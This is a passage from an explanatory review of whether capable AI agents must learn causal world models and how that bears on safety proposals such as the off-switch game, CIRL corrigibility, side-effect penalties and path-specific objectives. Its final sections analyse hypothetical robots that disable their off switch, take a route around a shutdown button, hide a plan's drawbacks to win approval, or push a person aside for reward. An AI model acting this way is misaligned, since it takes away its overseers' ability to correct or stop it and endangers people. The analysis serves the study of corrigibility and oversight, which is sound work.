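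They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret under all these shifts. The regret grows in proportion to the model's error. The result holds for any utility that depends on the same variables, so an agent that copes with every shift for one purpose has the information needed to serve other purposes in the same environment, including ones its developers did not intend.

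### When actions change the world

Richens and Everitt assumed that an agent's actions don't affect the environment mainly to simplify their proofs, so they expected their theorems to extend to agents whose actions do. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to sequences of decisions in which actions affect the environment.

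In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also study agents that act on the world, but they vary the goals instead of the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state, and its choices depend on the goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal consists of one or more sub-goals in a set order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

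Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and let the failure rate δ mean that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every such goal. If P is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a certain next state, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, this gives:

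| Sub-goals (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 50% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that performs only a tenth as well as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it maintains that performance over very long sequences.

This proof also uses the point at which the agent switches between options. The experimenter gives the agent two tasks to choose between, each of which involves taking the same action in the same state n times. In the first task, the action must lead to a certain result at most r times, and in the second, more than r times. The agent's choice reveals which task it is more likely to achieve. If the result follows 30% of the time and n is 100, an optimal agent switches from the second task to the first when r reaches 30. About n such choices are enough to estimate the probability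 of each transition, so the agent does not have to be good at every possible goal.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, even an agent that is optimal for goals with 101 sub-goals could misestimate that probability by 0.0014, which is 14 times its true value. The agent's choices are therefore compatible with a belief that the disaster never happens. The bound on the error only falls below the true probability when goals have more than about 20,000 sub-goals.

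The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes environments where damage is irreversible, such as the grid world of Shah and colleagues in which the trees never grew back. Rare and irreversible harms often matter most in a safety argument, and in these cases the theorem implies little or nothing about what a capable agent knows.

Richens and colleagues tested agents that were less consistent than the theorem requires, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every number of sub-goals tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee of accuracy. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for accurate recovery, at least in a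 simple environment.

### Short-sighted agents

With n = 1, the bound becomes useless. A stronger proof might still have shown that such agents need a world model, but Richens and colleagues show that they need none. They prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it has to achieve with its very next step, its choices put no limits on the individual transition probabilities.

Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether its options succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. A correct ranking is enough, much as in Fernández-Loría and Provost's examples. Knowing that ranking is still a small amount of causal knowledge under the definition of causal understanding used here, since it concerns what actions would bring about. But the agent can't work out from the ranking how a series of actions would turn out.

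This result shows that an agent can be optimal in the short run without a world model. A particular short-sighted agent may still have learned one, for instance because its training data made a model useful, so the result doesn't support a developer's claim that a system has no world model because it was trained only for immediate results.

### What goals leave undetermined

An agent that can achieve every goal in a fixed environment may still not know enough to cope with changes to that environment. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two parts, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same time step. To plan its actions, the agent needs the probability of each combination of X and Y after each action. These probabilities are almost always equally compatible with X causing Y and with Y causing X. The agent's own plans work in either case, but if somebody else sets Y from outside, the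 value of X depends on which causes which. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) adds that good performance on such goals does not, in general, determine counterfactuals, or what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of patients recover if treated and half recover if untreated. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep everyone else from recovering. Both possibilities give the same probability of recovery for each action, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing which is true or whether the treatment harmed a particular patient.

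### Average performance, chance and memory

The theorems so far require good performance in every case, and the 2025 proof assumes an agent that never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that do, provided their failure rate is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the proof's two tasks succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, without knowing anything about the environment. Under this condition, the error of the recovered model still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

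Nayebi replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average regret over a set of test goals. Each goal is a bet on one of two outcomes. Suppose the better bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. If an agent chooses the worse bet a fraction w of the time, its regret, meaning the fraction of the best achievable success rate that it loses, is 2w/3. An agent with 5% regret therefore chooses the worse bet 7.5% of the time. When the two bets are almost equally good, low regret reveals little about which one the agent prefers.

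The conclusion is weaker too. The average error of the recovered model is at most about

t/√n + δ/c,

where δ is now the average regret, and t and c depend on how unequal the outcomes of a bet must be to count as informative. For the 75% bets above, t is about 1.7 and c is two-thirds. If average regret is 5%, the bound is about 0.25 for n = 100 and about 0.09 for n = 10,000. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so long sequences of goals do not make up for mistakes as they do in the 2025 theorem. And because the result is an average over all transitions, the model could be badly wrong about a few of them.

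When the agent cannot see the whole state, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Nayebi notes that in such cases low regret does not reveal the mechanism without further assumptions. Cifuentes claims to extend the recovery of a world model to these environments, but Nayebi describes that extension as applying to fully observed goals. Nayebi instead proves that the agent must be able to predict what it will observe after a given series of actions well enough to choose the right side of most bets that are not close to even.

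Nayebi proves that even a perfect record on even-money bets does not, in general, determine the exact probabilities, since an agent makes the same bet on an event whether it has a 60% or a 90% chance. An experimenter can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. The chance at which the agent switches shows what probability it acts on, as in the umbrella example.

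Hidden states also make memory necessary. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms today, but earlier tests show that a drug has a 75% chance of working for one and a 25% chance for the other. A system that hasn't stored the test results can't distinguish the patients, so however it guesses whether the drug will work, it is right half the time on average. A system that has stored them can be right 75% of the time. Nayebi generalises this into a lower bound on the regret of any agent whose memory merges histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

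Yamin and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that are not told which environment they are in. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must arrive at the junction with something in its memory that distinguishes the buildings. If every near-optimal agent reaches the junction, a wrong turn reduces the agent's reward by 10, and its regret in each building is at most 1, then, ignoring discounts for delay, the distributions of its memory states in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

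This shows that the memory must distinguish the buildings, but not that it contains a map of either. To recover how actions work in each environment, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory is enough to estimate the value of actions for a further set of goals. They choose these goals so that an action's value is the average of some quantity over the states it may lead to. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because a memory that yields all those averages already contains most of what the theorem is meant to recover.

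### What follows about a given system

The 2024 theorem implies that a system without an adequate causal model will exceed the regret bound under at least one of the shifts, but it does not identify which one. Suppose an umbrella agent treats a needle that somebody has set by hand like any other reading. It expects a 74% chance of rain when the needle is low and 26% when it is high, while the true chance is 50% in both cases. The agent correctly takes the umbrella when the needle has been set to low, but when it has been set to high, the agent leaves the umbrella at home and loses 0.5 on average. If the umbrella were worth 5 in the rain instead of 2, the agent would take it in both cases, and only some less obvious mixture of shifts would expose its mistake. To tell whether a gap in a system's causal knowledge is dangerous, a developer has to know which shifts are likely and how much harm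 the resulting errors would do.

The theorems also do not show that any existing system satisfies their conditions. The imitators that braked when they saw a brake light and the agent that kept following a bad guide clearly did not. Inferring that a system has a causal model requires evidence that it performs well across the relevant changes, not just high scores under fixed conditions. The system must also have had no chance to learn from mistakes after each change, because a system that can easily practise in new conditions may eventually do well without having had causal knowledge at the start.

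Even where their conditions hold, the theorems show only that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. They don't show that the agent stores such a model as a distinct part or consults it when it plans, a point Richens and colleagues make about their own result. In principle, a table listing the right choice for every situation would satisfy the theorem. Such a table would be impossibly large for any realistic environment, which makes it more plausible that a capable system represents causes in some compact form, but this is a further argument about how systems learn. An agent can also have a good model but plan badly, in which case a reconstruction from its choices would miss some of what it knows.

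The results imply that if the data leave open which way a causal arrow points, and the direction affects which action is best under some shift, no training method can guarantee good performance under every shift from those data alone. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude for goals that a developer cannot avoid the difficulty of modelling the world by training an agent without an explicit model, because an agent general enough to meet the bound must learn the same information anyway.

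The 2024 theorem covers only variables that affect the utility, including those that affect it through what the agent observes. A system can satisfy the regret bound without having learned anything about other variables. For example, if an overseer's decisions never affected a system's results or what it observed, a developer cannot infer from the system's robustness that it has learned how the overseer makes decisions. But if those decisions did affect either one, and the system performs well under every kind of change in them, the developer cannot assume that it has learned nothing about how the overseer decides.

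An obvious objection is that the required range of shifts is extremely demanding, since the agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment. These include interventions on hidden variables and interventions that nobody could carry out, such as making it rain in the umbrella example. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation. They expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts also has part of the causal model, because loosening the regret bound loses only some of the causal relations, but they do not prove this.

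The umbrella example suggests that they are partly right. If the agent copes only with changes in pressure, its choices imply something about how pressure affects rain but nothing about the needle. How much they imply depends on the forced weather. Without it, the experimenter learns only that the chance of rain at low pressure is above one third. To find the exact figure without controlling the weather, the experimenter could vary the stakes, much as Nayebi varies the lottery. If taking the umbrella is worth v when it rains and −1 when it stays dry, an agent that knows the chance of rain is 80% will start taking it when v exceeds 0.25. An agent that chooses well at all stakes must therefore know the effect of this one intervention, and we need not assume anything about how it would handle others.

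## What a system can learn about causes from records, text and trials

A system that chooses well under every relevant change must have learned about causes, but the theorems do not specify the source. It may have learned from records of what happened, from text in which people explain why things happen, or from its own trials. These sources differ in how much they can teach it about causes.

### Two models that fit the same records

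Suppose a hospital's records show that half of the patients got a treatment, and that half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recovered. It is tempting to conclude that the treatment does nothing. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give two causal models that would both produce these records. In one, treatment is as good as random and has no effect. In the other, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

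| Kind of patient | In the records | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | treated, did not recover | does not recover | does not recover |
| B | untreated, did not recover | recovers | does not recover |
| C | untreated, recovered | recovers | recovers |
| D | treated, recovered | recovers | recovers |

The treatment helps only the B patients, who never get it. If the hospital treated everyone, 75% would recover in this model and 50% in the other. The records show only that the recovery rate if everyone were treated must be between 25% and 75%, because a quarter of all patients got the treatment and recovered, and nobody knows how the untreated half would have done with it. No statistic computed from the records gives a reason to prefer one figure in that range over another.

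Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions into three layers. The lowest layer holds questions of association, such as how many treated patients recover. The middle layer holds questions of intervention, such as how many would recover if the hospital treated everyone. The highest layer holds counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost every causal model, the answers on one layer do not settle all the questions on the layer above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between the two lower layers there are no exceptions. For every causal model, there is another that gives the same probabilities for all observations but a different prediction for some intervention. More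 observational data or computing power therefore cannot determine which of the two is correct.

In another of their examples, 74% of patients who take a certain drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, even though the drug lowers survival overall. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Patients who take the drug do better because doctors prescribe it mainly to those with high blood pressure, and in this model only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop that symptom. The same records also fit a model in which the drug has no effect on anyone's survival.

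### What it takes to choose between them

An experiment would settle the first example. If the hospital chose whom to treat by coin flip, half of the B patients would get the treatment, and 75% of treated patients would recover, compared with 50% of untreated patients.

Learning about causes without an experiment requires an added assumption. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) says that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. A common one is faithfulness, which says that separate influences between two variables never cancel out and leave them uncorrelated. The model with four kinds of patient requires such a cancellation, because the treatment helps but the records show no correlation. A hospital that assumes faithfulness can therefore reject that model and conclude from its records alone that the treatment does nothing,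 but it will be wrong if the cancellation is real.

Faithfulness also leaves many questions open. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each end up with a yes or a no. Either Ann flipped a coin and passed the result to Bob, who passed it to Carol, or Carol flipped it and passed the result through Bob to Ann. Each pass has a 10% chance of an error. Both accounts predict the same frequency for every combination of answers, and neither involves a coincidence, so faithfulness rules out neither. But if someone sets Ann's answer to yes, Carol will end up with a yes 82% of the time on the first account and 50% of the time on the second. Knowing who spoke first would settle which account is right, but the list of answers doesn't include that information.

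A system can sometimes learn more about causes from records of actions. A robot might learn from recordings to predict what happens when somebody pushes a red block to the left. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives two conditions under which this prediction also gives the effect of pushing. First, either the recorded actions were random, or nothing missing from the system's description of the scene influenced both the action and its result. Second, each action must occur at least sometimes in each kind of situation. If these conditions fail, the robot can make the same mistake as the hospital's system that withheld treatment from everyone.

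### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Kirk and Krueger argued in 2022 that making networks and datasets larger would not cure causal confusion as long as the data were static, meaning that the system has no influence on what it learns from. In their example, a person who wears shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't. A model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. If s is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, the model learns

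P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s).

If s is 80% in one city and 20% in another, the right forecast is 77% in the first city and 38% in the second. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both learns 57.5%, which is off by almost 20 points in each. Records from twenty more cities would change this number, but the model would still give the same forecast everywhere, and it would be right only in a city whose s matched the average. So it isn't enough for the dataset to include the city where people will use the model. Kirk and Krueger conclude that the model needs either labels that show where each record came from or a record of the sun itself.

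Labelling the data by city would correct the forecasts, but the model could not learn from the labels alone what effect shorts have. Suppose half of all days in the first city are sunny, people wear shorts on 80% of the sunny days and 20% of the others, and ice cream sales depend only on the sun. The labelled model correctly predicts ice cream sales on 77% of the days with shorts and 38% of the days without. If an ice cream seller handed out shorts because of these predictions, the rate would stay at 57.5% whatever people wore. The labels can still help reveal the problem, because a relation that changes from city to city probably depends on something the model cannot observe.

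When developers let models trained on static data take actions, those actions create situations that the data never covered. Kirk and Krueger thought this might not prevent a system from becoming highly competent, but was more likely to prevent it from reasoning with human concepts, which many alignment plans rely on.

### Objections and replies

The AI researcher Owain Evans objected that text is very different from a table of shorts and ice creams, because people often discuss causes, both in conversation and in scientific papers. To predict such text, a model would have to learn general principles, such as that correlation is not causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes the tides. Evans pointed out that he had learned most of his own science from books, without running controlled experiments.

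One of the post's authors granted in reply that models would probably learn to imitate how people talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. The author doubted that models would do this robustly, and questioned whether a model that can state a principle would apply it in its own internal reasoning. The author was more hopeful about models with access to external tools.

The causal hierarchy theorem does not count against Evans. A sentence such as "smoking causes cancer" records what people concluded from experiments and from assumptions about mechanisms, so a model that reads it gets information from the layer of interventions. General knowledge of this kind can also help a system interpret records that don't identify causes. The hospital's system needed to assign only a one-in-six probability to the possibility that doctors had treated the sicker patients, and a model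 that has read about medicine has good reason to consider that possibility. But it cannot learn from books whether the doctors at this hospital chose patients that way.

Another commenter argued that a deep network can infer variables that nobody recorded. If the data also include sunscreen, the network may infer that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream have a common cause. The authors answered that a statically trained model could form such a hypothesis but could not verify it without labels or interventions.

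The example suggests that inference reduces prediction errors but does not eliminate them. Suppose people use sunscreen on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days, whatever they wear. A model trained on both cities then predicts ice cream with a probability of 83.5% when shorts and sunscreen appear together. The correct figures are 88% in the sunny city and 70% in the other, so the errors are about 5 and 13.5 points instead of almost 20. With enough such clues, a model could infer the weather, or the place, almost perfectly. Large text collections contain many such clues. One commenter suggested that a model could often infer from the writing itself which website a passage came from.

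According to a related argument about compression, models should drop accidental patterns in favour of the true causal structure as they grow, because that structure summarises a large dataset more concisely. This may often be true, but it assumes, much as faithfulness does, that the truth is the simpler account. In the hospital with four kinds of patient, the simplest summary of the records is that the treatment does nothing. A model biased towards short explanations would adopt that summary even if the treatment cured every B patient.

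Kirk and Krueger thought the most important and most uncertain question was whether fine-tuning could correct the causal confusion left by static training. A commenter thought that a model might fail when it first began to act, but learn from its failures and stop being confused. Kirk and Krueger replied that this depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Further training on a new static dataset would mostly teach the model that dataset's correlations. Training on the results of its own actions would be better, but they did not know how much of this data would be enough or whether anyone could afford to collect it. They also warned that a model that suddenly lost its confusion during fine-tuning might quickly become much more capable. If that is right, a developer who measured a model's causal knowledge before fine-tuning would have to measure it again afterwards.

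The last objection was that causal confusion is a problem of ability and has little to do with alignment. The commenter argued that every system misjudges some consequences, as people did when they put lead in petrol. A superintelligence would too, perhaps in very subtle ways, but the commenter thought its other dangers mattered more. One author replied that a superintelligence would, almost by definition, not be causally confused. The post's claim was that static training might fail to produce a superintelligence but could still produce systems powerful enough to be widely deployed. The objection is correct under Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, but a safety argument has to cover mistakes as well as bad intentions.

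### Learning to experiment from recordings

The debate left out one kind of static data, recordings of someone running experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether an agent could learn from such recordings how to experiment, and then discover causes by itself.

The main task has five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph. The graph and the strengths of its arrows change every episode. The agent has five steps to explore, and in each it can set one variable to 4 or −4 and see what happens to the rest. It then finds out which variable to make as large as possible. The recordings show an expert who sets each variable once, starting at a random place in the order, works out the structure and takes the best action. The agents learned only to imitate these recordings and never acted during training.

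In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because of a common cause. In the test, D was the main influence on E and the agent had to make E large, so an agent that had only memorised which variables affect which would fail. The agents earned close to the best possible reward. Their choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or going by correlations.

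This result does not conflict with the hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contain interventions and the agent also intervenes when it meets a new graph. The agent did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced its exploration phase with one where it only watched the variables vary on their own, though it still did better than with no information. In response to Pearl's claim that systems trained on data alone remain on the lowest layer, they note that experimental results are still experimental results for someone who only reads about them.

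The agents also avoided the delusion of the imitator with the two boxes, because the expert here has no secret knowledge like the location of the prize. The expert explores in an order unrelated to the graph, then plans from results that the agent can also see. The expert's actions therefore carry little hidden information that an imitator could mistake for its own knowledge.

The recordings had to meet several conditions, the first of which was a variety of graph structures. The main training set had 1,277 different structures. Agents trained on 428 still coped with new structures to some extent, but those trained on 195 coped poorly. The agents coped better with changes in the form of the relationships, and those trained on linear relationships earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agents learned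 to experiment on only those five, even when the recordings had never included that combination.

In a harder task, the recordings also had to contain explanations. The agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and got a reward for picking the one that was unique in whichever feature counted in that episode. It could change an object's features to test which one mattered. Agents learned this much better if they also had to predict short explanations, such as that the object was uniquely square and that shape counted. Explanations helped even when the data didn't show which feature mattered. In one dataset, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. When each feature later singled out a different object, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and agents with explanations about texture chose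 by texture. The explanations supplied information missing from the data, much as Evans expected text to do, but false explanations would have misled the agents just as effectively.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could then identify the third feature by experiment, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did drastically worse when the expert in the examples stopped testing as soon as it found the answer and the third feature was texture, which came last in the testing order. None of those examples showed the expert testing texture or failing twice in a row.

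These are small worlds in which every experiment uses no resources and does no harm, and the designers chose the variables in advance. One intervention per variable is also not enough if causes interact, because the agent then has to set several variables at once, as Lampinen and colleagues note. They expect training on a system's own actions to produce more robust strategies than passive learning does. Other evidence on imitation was less favourable. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Kosoy and colleagues found in 2022 that neither imitators nor agents trained by reinforcement learning could transfer what they had learned to causal structures held back from training.

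### What training by interaction adds

Kirk and Krueger assumed that the great bulk of training would use static data. Developers now also train leading models by reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve using tools, such as writing a program, running it and reading the error message. When the model changes a line of code and a test then fails, it observes the result of its own intervention. As in other on-policy learning, facts hidden from the model cannot have influenced its choice. The main premise of the 2022 argument therefore no longer holds for things a model can manipulate in training.

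The studies of 2025 and 2026 answer only parts of the separate question of whether models then become better at learning about causes in general. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on questions from all three layers of Pearl's hierarchy, about causal graphs with ten yes-or-no variables. They used two methods, reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the final answer and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on correct answers.

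In models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning gave better results on questions about association and intervention, and transferred better from one layer of causal question to another. It did worse in the smallest model, and in models of every size when they were both trained and tested on counterfactual questions. In the models where it worked, it reduced derivation errors, such as treating an intervention as an observation.

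The prompt in this study contained the whole causal graph with all its probabilities, so the models never had to find out what causes what. They learned to calculate the effects of interventions from a known causal model, which is useful. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning, because the models trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning and the others gave only the answer. Reasoning had a large effect, since a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step without any extra training beat a model of the same size that was trained on the task but answered directly.

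*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 85.7% on reworded causal questions. The questions were in text, and the models had no opportunity to experiment.

Lu and colleagues trace the smallest model's failure to its poor reasoning before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does now and then. In their setup, the model made 32 attempts at each question. If it reasons correctly in one attempt out of ten, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 32 will earn a reward that training can build on. If it does so in one out of a thousand, the chance is about 3%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified setting, where success depended on whether the base model already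 gave the desired behaviour enough probability. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports the same result for reasoning skills more generally, based on controlled experiments with synthetic tasks.

If this holds for causal learning too, text and interaction complement each other. A model that has read many accounts of controlled experiments will sometimes try one, and reinforcement learning can then make it do so more often. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) builds on this idea by having a language model with 1.5 billion parameters propose four possible interventions at a time, and training it to prefer the most informative to the least informative. A language model should make reasonable first guesses because much of the text it has read is about causes. However, the model's prompt includes the arrows of the causal graph,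 so it only has to find out how the mechanisms work.

A system that can run experiments won't necessarily run good ones. Psychologists study causal learning with a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Under an "or" rule, any one of these objects is enough, and under an "and" rule, it takes two together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a 2025 study in which language model agents reliably worked out "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, a bias they share with human adults but not with young children. A learner can miss an "and" rule by testing objects only one at a time, since the machine then never lights up. Five objects require five single tests but make ten pairs, and a learner who doesn't suspect an interaction has no reason to try the pairs.

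Isolating the benefit of interaction requires comparing a learner who chooses experiments with one who only watches the same experiments and results. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) did this with 204 adults, half of whom explored freely while each of the others saw one explorer's tests. It ran language models on the active version, with 48 trials per model, so it does not provide the same comparison for them. *CausaLab* (2026) addresses a different problem, that a model may answer from memory. Its agents use a limited number of interventions to study an invented physical system whose causal model they cannot see. Researchers could use environments like this to test whether a model that has practised on software tasks is also better at discovering causes elsewhere.

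Until such evidence exists, it is safer to assume that a system has learned from its own interventions only about things it could affect in training. A model trained on programming tasks can learn from many thousands of attempts what happens when it edits a file and which answers a human or automated grader rewards. It has never changed a hospital's treatment policy and observed the results, so for the effects of such changes it still depends on what people have written and on records of what doctors chose to do.

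## Safety arguments that need the system to understand causes

Several well-known proposals for making AI systems safe give no protection unless someone correctly predicts what certain actions would cause. In some proposals, the system itself must make these predictions. In others, the designers can supply the causal graph, and the system can know little about causes as long as the graph is correct.

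### Deferring to a person with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good its plan is. It can bypass the switch and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or show the person the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0 to the person, and carrying out the plan is worth U, which may be negative.

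Suppose the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the person can tell how good the plan is and presses the switch only when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a person who always chooses well, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

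Now suppose the robot believes that the switch goes off at random 20% of the time, as if struck by lightning. Waiting is worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the robot disables the switch. The switch goes off one time in five in both cases, so the robot cannot tell them apart by frequency alone. It has to know whether the plan's value influences the press through what the person knows and wants.

For a robot that would otherwise act at once, the gain from waiting is

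Cov(permission, U) − P(switch-off) × E(U),

where permission is 1 if the person lets the plan go ahead and 0 if not. The covariance is 4.8 with the informed person and zero with lightning, so the robot gains 4 by waiting in one case and loses 0.8 in the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar split for normally distributed values.

Real people are somewhere in between. If the person judges the plan correctly with probability r, waiting is worth 12r − 4, and the robot should wait when r is above two-thirds. A robot that overestimates r may wait when it shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Training could also lead a robot to underestimate r. If technicians stop it on a fixed schedule during testing, the stops in its records are unrelated to what it was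 doing. If it expects its later owners to stop it the same way, it will have no reason to leave the switch alone.

The person's permission also has to stay informative. A robot that hides a drawback of its plan and then takes the person's silence as approval makes the same mistake as the dog in Ashton's simulation, which set the barometer itself and then trusted the reading. (Whether a robot would have reason to tamper with its overseer in this way is a question for the next section.)

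Deference can protect people from a system's causal mistakes as well as from its mistakes about their wishes. Even a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may lack a fact that the person has, and so choose an action the person knows would be disastrous. But this protection depends on the robot allowing that it may be wrong. A robot that is certain of U will wait for a person's decision only if that person never errs. The hospital's system, which was sure that withholding treatment raised the recovery rate, would have treated a doctor's objection as an error. Designers could make a robot very uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially if it has many options. In their model, the person's decision is also the only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, consult them and then decide by itself.

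Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot may have the wrong model of what people value. (CIRL is the wider family of games in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.) In Carey's game, a safe route is always worth 1 to the person, and a risky route is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot counts the −50 as 54. This robot always rates the risky route above the safe one, so it takes the risky route whatever the person orders. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can ever win.

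Adding a shutdown button on the risky route changes nothing. The robot assumes that people nearly always give the best order and occasionally give a random one. Its mistake about values leads it to conclude that shutting down is never best, so it can only explain the command as a random slip, and it gets the cause of the command wrong.

If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, the person can order the safe route first and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This plan is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified. The designers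 then need to know that the system has no way around that module, which is also a causal claim.

### Limits on side effects

A penalty for side effects is meant to stop a system from doing great damage on the way to a modest goal. Manheim objects that the system computes the penalty from the same causal model that produced the plan. A stricter penalty can even make matters worse. Suppose a system has to protect a farm's grain from birds and, as in Manheim's example, its model leaves out the other pests that the birds eat.

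| Plan | Predicted gain | Predicted side effects | Actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the birds | 10 | 1 | 31 |
| Cover the fields with nets | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The system scores each plan by its gain minus λ times its predicted side effects, where λ is the strictness of the penalty. Shooting scores 10 − λ and nets score 8 − 2λ, so shooting scores higher at every λ. When λ is above 4, nets score worse than doing nothing, but the system will go on shooting birds until λ reaches 10, so the penalty rules out the harmless plan first. Searching through many plans makes this error more likely, because plans whose side effects the system has overlooked receive unusually small penalties. People who judge the plans by the system's forecasts are exposed to the same error.

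The best reply is the one that also applied to the hospital's system, that a modest suspicion of the truth is enough. Let w be the probability it gives to the hypothesis that removing the birds would do 30 units of further damage. The expected side effects of shooting are then 1 + 30w, and nets score higher when

w > 1/30 + 1/(15λ).

At λ = 1 the system needs to give the truth a probability of 10%, and at λ = 2 about 7%, so a stricter penalty now has the effect its designers intended. A system could also penalise itself for interfering with anything whose effects it knows little about, whether or not it can identify a possible harm. It would then only need to recognise that nobody has tested what happens to a farm without birds.

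This premise requires less of the system than a correct forecast would, and it is more plausible for a system that has read widely about ecology. It is still a premise about causes, because the system has to tell which of its plans are untested in a way that matters. Almost every plan is new in some respect, so a system that penalized itself for every new plan would do very little.

### Objectives that leave out some causal paths

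Designers sometimes know that a system should not use a certain part of the world as a means to its goal, even though they could not say what state that part should be in. A person's political beliefs are an example. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a part delicate in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They train the system on the value its action would have if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action, so the system gains nothing by influencing that part.

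Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues make the person's position the delicate variable and compute every reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and taking the short way then earns nothing, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot updates the position and takes the short way.

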